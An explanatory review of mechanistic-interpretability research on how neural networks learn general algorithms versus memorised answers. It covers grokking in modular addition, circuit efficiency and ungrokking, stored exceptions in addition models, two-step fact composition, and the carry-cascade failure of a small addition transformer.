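# When learned algorithms fall back to memorisation: how knowing a model's mechanism reveals where it fails

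## Learned algorithms, memorisation and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, but it does not specify how the network should compute those outputs. A network that has fitted a set of addition problems may have learned a method for adding, or it may have stored the answers.

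A *learned algorithm* is a general procedure that a network acquires in training and uses to compute answers for inputs it has never seen. *Memorisation* means producing an answer or a text because the network stored that particular item in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks, and they have worked out the learned algorithm in a number of cases, mostly for narrow tasks. Such a reconstruction explains the network's right answers and also helps in finding wrong ones. Every procedure works only under certain conditions, so failures may occur at *edge cases*, the rare inputs that violate one of those conditions.

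### From text to prediction

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each position in the text that all the layers share. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can retrieve a name from the beginning. *MLP layers* transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token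 with the highest score is the model's prediction for the next token.

Since the layers only add to the stream, researchers can ask what each component contributed. Often a small part of the network is responsible for most of its performance on a given task. The subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour is called a *circuit*. In a much-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper found a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With every other head switched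 off, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name. This measures the circuit's *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

### A table of sums and a rule for adding

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, using 40,000 of the 16 million possible problems. A table with 40,000 entries would get every training problem right, and so would the ordinary rule of adding column by column and carrying, so the two can't be distinguished by training score. They differ on problems outside the training set, where the rule still works but the table has no entry.

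Du and colleagues trained one network that had to both memorise and add. They replaced 5% of the training sums with random false ones, wrong in every digit, so that correct addition could not produce them. By the end of training, the model gave nearly all of those false answers, which it must have memorised, and also solved nearly all the problems it had never seen.

Correct output is weak evidence of storage too. A common definition, which *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites in a study of code-writing models, counts exact reproduction of training content as memorisation. But a model that can add will reproduce "3012+2473=5485" whether or not the line was in its training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discusses a stricter, counterfactual definition: a model has memorised a text only if models trained without that text do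 badly on it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the same idea in terms of compression. They write the memorisation of an item $x$ as

$$H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $x$, $\theta$ is a reference model of the data in general, and $\hat\theta$ is the trained model under study. If the reference model can already work out a sum, the trained model saves no further bits on it, and the sum does not count as memorised.

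### Tests from outside and inside the network

The simplest test is to use *held-out data*, examples of the same kind that the researchers kept out of training. This is close to conclusive for a small model trained from scratch, but not for a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers blanked out answer options in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Leading commercial models restored the missing options far more often than chance, which suggests that the questions were in their training data.

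When the training data are unknown, a model's size can help show whether it has memorised its answers. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on random strings, where memorising is the only way to reduce the error, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one adjustable number). They estimate a capacity of about 13.6 million bits for a model with the depth and width of the one in the addition experiment. An answer between 2000 and 9998 takes about 13 bits, so the 40,000 training answers need about half a million bits and would fit many times over. A table of all 16 million answers would need about 200 million bits, roughly fifteen times the model's capacity. A model of that size that gets random problems right across the whole range therefore cannot be looking them up in a plain table.

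To see what the network does instead, researchers have to look inside it. Du and colleagues used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal values, and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate internal state into a prediction as if it were the final one. They found that on the problems with false answers, the network still computed the true sum before giving the false one. Late in the network, the internal state gave the first digit of the correct sum about half the time and that of the stored answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, the figure for the correct sum was near zero and the figure for the stored answer was near 100%.

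A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore class probes as observation tools, separate from interventions, in which the experimenter changes an internal value and records the effect. The bluntest intervention, *ablation*, removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The experimenter can set the contribution to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of a signal. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that setting values to zero can push a model into states that never occur naturally, where the resulting damage misleads the experimenter.

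Ablation can partly separate memorised content from general skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that matter little on average across many inputs. They expected each memorised item to rely on its own directions and general skills to share theirs. When they removed such directions from three layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model, recitation of memorised passages fell to 3–16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95–106%. Recall of facts without a source text fell to 74–86%, and arithmetic to 66–74%. Merullo and colleagues note that the model may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions that the edit also removed.

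*Activation patching* is more selective. It copies internal values from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's values with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching components that deal only with language or grammar has no effect, because the two sentences share both. The same method can help distinguish a rule for addition from a table of memorised sums. If a model adds column by column, copying in the values that represent another problem's tens digits should change the tens digit of the answer in a predictable way, but there is no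 reason to expect this if the model stores each answer whole.

Heimersheim and Nanda are more cautious about patching than *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which states that it allows definitive causal claims. Their reasons for caution matter for edge cases. Copying values from a normal run into a disrupted one tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*, and the answers can differ. Networks also contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the main name-copying heads at once, the preference for the right name dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompt the experimenter chose, so it usually does not extend to edge cases.

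### Facts that only storage can supply

Some tasks, such as recalling which sport an athlete plays, have no rule to find. In *Fact Finding*, a series of Alignment Forum posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, does this for 1,500 athletes. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those layers did it.

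In a later post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that the failure was partly due to the task. Knowing one basketball player's team doesn't help a model name another's. The team call a property that many examples share a *macrofeature*, and one that picks out a single example or a small cluster a *microfeature*. An algorithm is readable when its intermediate steps represent macrofeatures that are relevant to the answer, as edges are in image recognition. A pure memorisation task has no such macrofeatures, because a model could use them to make good guesses about new cases. The intermediate steps are then arbitrary mixtures of individual items, and the only full description of the mechanism is a *lookup table*, the list of inputs and outputs.

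That conclusion may be too strong for facts that are related to one another. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise which points in a network were neighbours, one pair at a time. The distances between the models' internal vectors came to reflect the layout of the whole network, even for pairs of points that had never appeared together. Stored facts can evidently acquire a readable structure when together they describe something with a shape, though a list of athletes and their sports has much less shape than a network.

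Many tasks combine a general rule with memorisation. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" works for most nouns but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. A lookup table can also be one step in a general algorithm. A person adding long numbers on paper recalls the hundred sums of two single digits and applies a rule for moving from column to column, and this method works for numbers of any length. Finding a lookup table in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network has memorised the task.

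### Three ways to be wrong about 42 + 58

A *fallback* is the behaviour that a model shows on inputs where its usual algorithm does not give the right answer. Often the model is still using that same algorithm. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but has no way to carry. For 42 + 58 it gets 9 in the tens column and 0 in the units, and answers 90. The same rule gives the right answer for 42 + 51, because no column adds up to more than nine. A real addition model with a less obvious gap in its carrying shows how researchers can trace such a fault to the weights.

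Another model might have no exact procedure for this pair and rely on rough cues instead. Two numbers of about this size add up to something near 100, and a 2 and an 8 make the last digit 0, so it might answer 110. This model is using a *heuristic*, a simple rule that is right on many inputs but not all. A third model might have seen the false equation "42+58=137" in training, an example from Du and colleagues, and answer 137 because it memorised that equation.

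Only 137 is memorisation in the strict sense. The model computes the other two answers incorrectly from the numbers in the problem. Calling all three "memorisation" hides what a repair would have to change, since fixing the missing carry means adding a computation, while fixing the false equation means removing something stored. The output alone may not show which kind of error occurred, because a model could also have stored the line "42+58=90". Telling them apart requires the tests above, and it is harder in networks where [general rules and stored answers form at different times in training](#) and then coexist.

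### From a mechanism to its edge cases

Researchers who know a model's mechanism can search for its failures deliberately. They list the conditions the mechanism needs to give the right answer, then build inputs that break one of them. The name circuit in GPT-2 small needs exactly one of the two names to occur twice. Wang and colleagues repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John hands over the milk. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control version, where the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

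The prediction was right about the direction but left much unexplained. If repetition were the model's only cue, repeating both names should have left it guessing, with errors on about half the prompts. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand the errors. Some heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) returned to prompts of this kind and found that the isolated circuit handled them better than the full model did, so the repeated name acting through those 26 heads cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

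A harder problem is that a circuit can fail to reproduce most of a model's ordinary mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared several circuits for the name task with the full model, which gets fewer than 1% of the prompts wrong. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it gets wrong. On most of the model's errors, the circuits got the answer right. When Zhang and colleagues added back 63 attention-head contributions that the original circuit had omitted, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, and it still matched almost as many of the model's correct answers.

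They had restored, among other things, the influence of the object being given. Replacing the information about the object, such as a bone, with that from the same sentence about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The rule "avoid the repeated name" doesn't involve objects, so nobody listing its conditions would have thought to vary them. Reasoning from a mechanism to its edge cases finds the failures of that mechanism. To find errors that come from the rest of the network, researchers need to check the circuit against the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

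## How stored answers and general rules compete inside one network

A network can hold both a general rule and a store of training answers for the same task. Researchers have studied their competition most closely in small networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic, because they can write down the rule these networks learn and measure how much it contributes to each answer.

### Adding numbers on a circle

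In *modular addition*, numbers wrap round at a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 such problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had discovered such delayed generalisation in 2021 and named it *grokking*.

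The rule that the network learned treats numbers as angles. For each of a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, the network gives the number $a$ the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention heads and the MLP layer then use two standard identities to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, these are

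$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y.$$

The last step gives a score to every candidate answer $c$. This logit is approximately a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when $c$ equals $a+b$ or $a+b-113$, so wrapping round needs no separate step.

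At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 1400/113 of a turn, which is 44/113 after removing complete turns. The angle for 50 is 22/113 of a turn. Together they make 66/113, which is also the angle for 37, so 37 scores 1. But a single frequency barely separates some answers. The angle for 45 is 65/113 of a turn, so 45 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and an answer that scores well at one usually scores badly at another. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4.

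Ablations confirmed that the network depends on this rule. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so whatever else the network was still computing slightly harmed its answers.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

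Once they knew the final rule, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They used two measures. The *restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it shows how well the rule would do alone. The *excluded loss* is the error on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing, so it shows how well the network could do from memory. These measures divided the training into three phases:

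- **Memorisation**, up to epoch 1,400. The network fitted the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rose, which means that the network was coming to depend on the rule even for examples it had already memorised. Its error on unseen problems stayed as high as before.
- **Cleanup**, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The network lost its stored answers, and its error on unseen problems suddenly dropped.

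The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had built the rule. Until cleanup, the memorising part of the network probably also produced wrong output for problems it had never seen. Someone who found the trigonometric rule in the network at epoch 9,000 and used it to predict the network's answers would have been wrong, even though the rule was there.

Computing the two measures requires knowing the final frequencies, so researchers can use them to explain a transition afterwards but not to forecast when it will come.

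### What it costs to store an answer

The stored answers worked perfectly on the training data, so it is not obvious why training should remove them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the removal to *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

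where the first term is the error on the training examples, $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The error falls when the network gives right answers with more confidence, which means larger logits and usually larger weights, while the penalty pushes the weights down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it gets a large logit out of small weights. When two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

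On this account, grokking needs a general rule that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers. Both tables were right about the training problems, and one was also right about the test problems. The simulated network never generalised when the table that was right about both was less efficient, and it generalised without delay when the two tables were equally quick to learn.

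The account also predicts when a network should memorise. Each new training example adds another answer to store, so memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general rule handles new examples without changing. Memorising is probably more efficient for a handful of examples, so there should be a *critical dataset size* at which the two solutions are equally efficient. After long training, a network should end up with the general rule if its dataset is larger than this and with stored answers if it is smaller. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because it does not change which circuit is more efficient.

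To measure separately how large the weights must be for memorising and for using the rule, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained others on so much data that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric rule. To produce logits of the same size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of training examples grew, while the networks that used the rule needed weights of the same size whatever the amount of data. Individual runs varied a good deal, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than those that used the rule.

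A more surprising prediction was that a network could go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 problems, so that they had the rule, and then continued training on a small part of the same data. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but this data was not new, and the networks already got every example in it right. If the smaller set was small enough, accuracy on the other problems still fell, in some cases to almost zero. Accuracy on the training examples stayed at 100%, so the drop could not be detected from training accuracy alone. It was abrupt and came at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this return to memorisation *ungrokking* and found it in many of the nine other tasks they tried.

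They also looked for networks in which the two solutions were evenly matched. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen problems, a result they call *semi-grokking*. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allowed such mixtures but didn't require them.

The critical size depends on a network's training history. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% accuracy on unseen problems, while networks that had already learned the rule maintained that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept". Training favours the more efficient solution, but the path of training also affects which circuits it finds.

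### Later tests of the efficiency account

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents circuit efficiency as an explanation that made successful predictions. The explanation's largest gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that some networks grok without weight decay. They suggest that ordinary training itself favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without it.

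Much of the later argument concerns the *weight norm*, the overall size of a network's weights. One view is that a network generalises when its norm reaches a suitable range. Another, the efficiency account, is that the norm falls because the network has found a solution that needs smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called the causal relationship unclear and found some truth in both views.

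Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested it by intervention. They recorded the norm at which a network generalised when left alone, then held other networks at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of that norm throughout training. The networks generalised at every level, but the time they took grew in proportion to $e^{7.5\rho}$, so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the wait. The norm evidently controls only when these networks generalise, not whether they do. This does not rule out the efficiency account, which concerns how a network divides its weights between two circuits, because Truong and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits. Their delay law also changed when they added layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in transformers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a theoretical paper from the same group, is closer to Varma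 and colleagues' picture. It derives a delayed switch from a high-norm memorising solution to a low-norm structured one. If weight decay is very weak, the switch takes too long to see, and if weight decay is very strong, the network never memorises.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. Singh and colleagues used distillation, training networks to match the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition with a different wrap-around point. The new networks were trained on addition that wraps round at 107, using only 20% of the problems, which Singh and colleagues regard as less than the critical amount. These networks generalised quickly without weight decay, even as their weights grew, and Singh and colleagues say this refutes explanations based on weight decay. Without the teacher, none generalised from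 20% of the data, with or without weight decay. A teacher's probabilities can carry information about the rule that bare answers lack, so distillation changes the competition between storing answers and computing them.

The 20% training set, about 2,290 problems, may not have been below the critical size, because some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised fully from fewer than 2,050 problems after millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues stopped training at 30,000 epochs, so their threshold may mark the point where generalisation becomes too slow to observe.

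A network can generalise late without having memorised its training data. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple linear network trained on a random task that it could not memorise. For a long time its test error stayed well above its training error, and then the gap suddenly closed, as in grokking. The network had learned one part of the task's structure and was slow to learn the next. For modular addition, the evidence of memorisation comes from measurements inside the network, and the learning curve alone would not have been enough.

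The efficiency account also assumes that memorising is quicker to learn than the general rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that this depends on network size. They timed how long small transformers took to generalise on modular division, and how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalised at once, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training set, because memorising would have taken them longer. In larger networks, memorising was faster and grokking appeared.

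The network size at which the two times crossed was a good guide to where grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high. Song and Ye also extended their fitted curves to larger problems and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently once the wrap-around point exceeded about 168. There were five cases beyond that limit, the highest at 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The results for small networks also limit what can be inferred from capacity, since a model with room to store a table of answers may still have learned the rule.

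### Exceptions stored on top of a rule

Sometimes a network needs both a general rule and stored answers to fit its data. Du and colleagues trained an addition network with 5% false answers, and it went on computing the true sum even where it had memorised a false one. It learned in the opposite order from a grokking network. By step 4,000 it gave correct answers to nearly all the problems with false labels, although it had seen only false answers to them. It began to memorise the exceptions only after step 5,000. This result fits the idea that training favours solutions that need less storage, since a rule plus 2,000 exceptions takes less storage than 40,000 separate answers. Du and colleagues don't claim that rules generally come first.

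Researchers traced one exception to individual neurons. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. The neuron with the most influence on this false answer had originally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the network memorised the exception, the neuron's activation for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums stayed much the same, though noisier. The neuron no longer supported the correct answer to this one problem, which helped the network output 6108 instead.

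Du and colleagues call such small local changes *outlier heuristics*. To test how much the network relied on them, they took its MLP activations from before it memorised the exceptions and copied them into the finished network. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the network's ability to produce the false answers but hardly affected ordinary addition.

The exceptions were also easy to override. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of the answer, the network completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly. For 3536 + 4028, replacing the memorised 6 with a 7 would usually be enough for the network to produce 7564. This network falls back from memory to the rule, because it computes the correct answer even when it has stored an exception, and can output that answer if something disturbs the exception.

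A second task showed that stored exceptions can depend on the rule's intermediate results. The network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires it to work out that the mentor is Drew and then recall Drew's crush. Here too, some training answers were false. When Du and colleagues erased the information about the middle person from the network's internal values, the network got worse at recalling these false answers, even though it could in principle have memorised them without identifying that person. The erasure did more damage to its correct answers to new questions.

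This overlap makes it hard to remove memorised content without damaging a skill. It may partly explain why a language model got worse at arithmetic when Merullo and colleagues edited memorised passages out of it. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2%, 5% and 10% false answers, but they expect generalisation to collapse if these exceptions to the rule make up a large enough share.

### Two-step questions and the position of stored facts

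When a rule depends on stored facts, it matters where in the network those facts are. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, a model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". Michelle is the *bridge*, the person who connects the two facts. The networks learned 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities.

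The training data included all the single facts and many of the two-step combinations, but Wang and colleagues left 5% of the facts out of every training combination. Questions that combine these isolated facts are *out-of-distribution*, which means they differ systematically from the training data.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of the familiar facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. It still had not learned to combine the isolated facts after two million steps.

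The order of the layers explains this. Using activation patching and the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers, up to the fifth, look up the first fact and pass on the bridge, and the layers above look up the second fact. A standard transformer uses each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't retrieve what the lower layers have stored. The network therefore needs a copy of Michelle's year of birth in both the lower and the upper layers.

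Training stores a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if that fact serves as the second step in some training example, and the isolated facts never do. On questions about isolated facts, the network still followed the general procedure and worked out the bridge correctly, but the layers where it looked up the second fact had no copy of it.

A network can compare two facts without storing a second copy of either. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on comparisons, such as which of two people is older. After grokking, the network looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. Isolated facts were stored in the same place as all the others, so the network could compare them too. The two tasks look alike from the outside because each combines two stored facts, and only the internal analysis explains why the network fails at one of them.

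The same analysis helps explain how fast the networks generalised. In the composition task, the training data held 7.2 combinations for every familiar fact. A network that memorises everything has to store these combinations as well as the facts, or 8.2 items per fact, while the two-step procedure needs at most two copies of each fact. The networks generalised sooner when there were more combinations per fact. At 18 per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made no difference.

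Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, because the make-up of the data is what matters in their task. The two findings are compatible because in both tasks the outcome depends on how much capacity the rule needs relative to memorising. In modular addition, the rule needs the same capacity however many examples there are, so more data always favour it over memorising. In Wang and colleagues' task, each new entity brings facts that both solutions have to store.

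### Attempts to repair two-step reasoning

If the missing upper copy is the cause, a network should handle an isolated fact in the first step and fail only when the second step needs one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found this pattern. Large language models show a similar pattern. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier analyses found that these models often retrieve the right bridge but fail to use it in their higher layers. The cause is harder to establish in these models because researchers can't control which facts were combined in their training data.

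One remedy is to let the model write down the intermediate step. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis of model capacity that found that a model often has to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing the intermediate step, and that writing the step avoids this. Once the model has written "Michelle", the name enters the first layer like any other word, so the model needs only the copy of the fact stored in the lower layers.

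Another remedy is to change the architecture so that both steps can use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved performance on isolated facts, but sharing is not always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers twice, on data with few combinations per fact. It correctly answered at most 1.2% of the questions about isolated facts, no better than an ordinary transformer.

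Zhang and Chen suggest that the second pass receives the bridge in the wrong form. The network learned to recall facts about Michelle when given the vector for the word "Michelle", but after the first pass her identity is only part of a larger internal state. They therefore built a family of looped models called Baton, which turn the first pass's prediction of the bridge back into the vector for that word before the second pass begins. When training scored only the final answers, two of the three versions reached 98–100% on questions about isolated facts.

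Language models, however, are trained to predict every word. When trained this way, Baton-H, one of the two successful versions, scored essentially zero. At the position where it needed to work out the bridge, training rewarded it for predicting the next word of the question instead. When Zhang and Chen removed that single training target, all four runs learned the task, peaking between 81% and 98%, but then fell to between 1% and 13% by the end.

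The other version, Baton-Q₀, computes the bridge in a separate stream that has no training target of its own. When it was trained on every word, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average, and its six runs ended anywhere from 14% to 86%. Zhang and Chen found that the decline occurred in the second step, while the network could still recall both facts separately. Unlike the networks that ungrokked, these lost a general ability without any change in their training data.

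## A small addition model and the carries it cannot resolve

People who add on paper start with the units because carries move from right to left. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it has to give the first digit of a sum before writing the later ones, even though a carry from the later columns may change the first digit. In 55555 + 44444, every column adds up to 9 and the answer is 99999. If the last 4 becomes a 5, the units column produces a carry, which turns the 9 in the next column into a 10, and so on to the front of the number, making the answer 100000. A carry that passes through two or more columns that each add up to 9 is a *carry cascade*.

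In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small transformer to add, worked out its method and concluded that the method can't handle cascading carries. They say their analysis predicted this failure and their experiments confirmed it.

### Addition as a set of small tasks

The work grew out of an observation by Nanda and colleagues, who had trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition and noticed that the error on each digit of the answer dropped at a different time. Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, a hackathon report, proposed an explanation before running any experiments. It assumed that the network splits addition into the smallest possible tasks and learns them separately. Three of these tasks concern a single column:

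- **Base add** gives the last digit of the column's sum and ignores carries, so 5 + 6 gives 1.
- **Make carry** checks whether the sum is 10 or more.
- **Sum 9** checks whether the sum is exactly 9.

The check for 9 is necessary because a column that sums to 9 produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry that arrives from the right. Two further tasks use these results, one to add an ordinary carry and the other to pass a carry through a 9. Quirke estimated that base add alone would get about half the digits right, ordinary carries would add 45 percentage points, and carries through a 9 would add the last 5. On this view, a network should learn carries through a 9 late, because they are rare and depend on the other tasks. Quirke did not predict that a network would fail to learn them.

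Quirke and Barez then studied a one-layer model with three attention heads. It reads two five-digit numbers, one digit per token, and writes a six-digit answer. There are 10 billion such problems. The paper gives the number of training examples as both 1.8 million and about 1.5 million, less than 0.02% of the total in either case, and every training step used fresh problems. The model's low error on problems in general therefore had to come from calculation.

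Ablation showed that the model starts calculating at the equals sign. The problem and answer together take up 18 positions, and replacing the model's internal values at the first 11 with averages made little difference. From the equals sign on, the model calculates one answer digit at each position, just before writing it. Starting earlier would not have helped, although Quirke and Barez thought the model could have looked for carries as the digits of the second number arrived. A one-layer transformer has only one round of attention, in which the heads read the original digits, so it cannot pass a result from one position to a later one.

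At each step, the three heads read three neighbouring columns. One reads the column whose answer digit comes next and supplies its base sum. Another reads the column to the right and indicates whether it produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third reads one column further right and indicates only whether there is a carry. The evidence is strongest for the base-sum head. On problems without carries, averaging out its contribution raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while averaging out either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

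The MLP layer has to combine the outputs of the three heads, which can take two, three and ten values, giving 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the layer stores the right digit for each combination. They note that the layer is large enough to do this, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, one step of the model's algorithm is a lookup table.

### Working through 445 + 555

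The paper sets out the whole method as pseudocode. If $D_n$ and $D'_n$ are the two digits in column $n$, counting from 0 at the units, the answer digit is

$$A_n = (D_n + D'_n + c_n) \bmod 10.$$

The carry $c_n$ is 1 in two situations: when column $n-1$ adds up to 10 or more, and when column $n-1$ adds up to 9 while column $n-2$ adds up to 10 or more. Otherwise it is 0. (The code as printed omits carries out of the units column, which must be a misprint, since ordinary sums would then go wrong.)

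For 445 + 555, the correct answer is 1000. With a zero in front of each number to make room for the fourth digit, the method gives the following:

| Column | Its sum | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
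| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 0000. The carry starts in the units and should reach the thousands, three columns away, but the rule covers only two. The hundreds digit is correct because it is only two columns from the units.

No choice of entries in the 60-key table could fix this error. The thousands digit is 1 in 445 + 555 = 1000 and 0 in 445 + 554 = 999, but the three heads give the MLP layer the same outputs for that digit in both sums, so both use the same table entry. Among random five-digit sums with this combination of outputs, a carry reaches the thousands column only about 8% of the time, so storing 0 gives the correct digit more often.

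In this fallback, the model applies the same rule to a problem the rule cannot handle. It need not have stored 0000 as the answer, because the method that correctly solves 45 + 55 also produces 0000 here. Even the lookup table gives the correct output for the inputs it receives.

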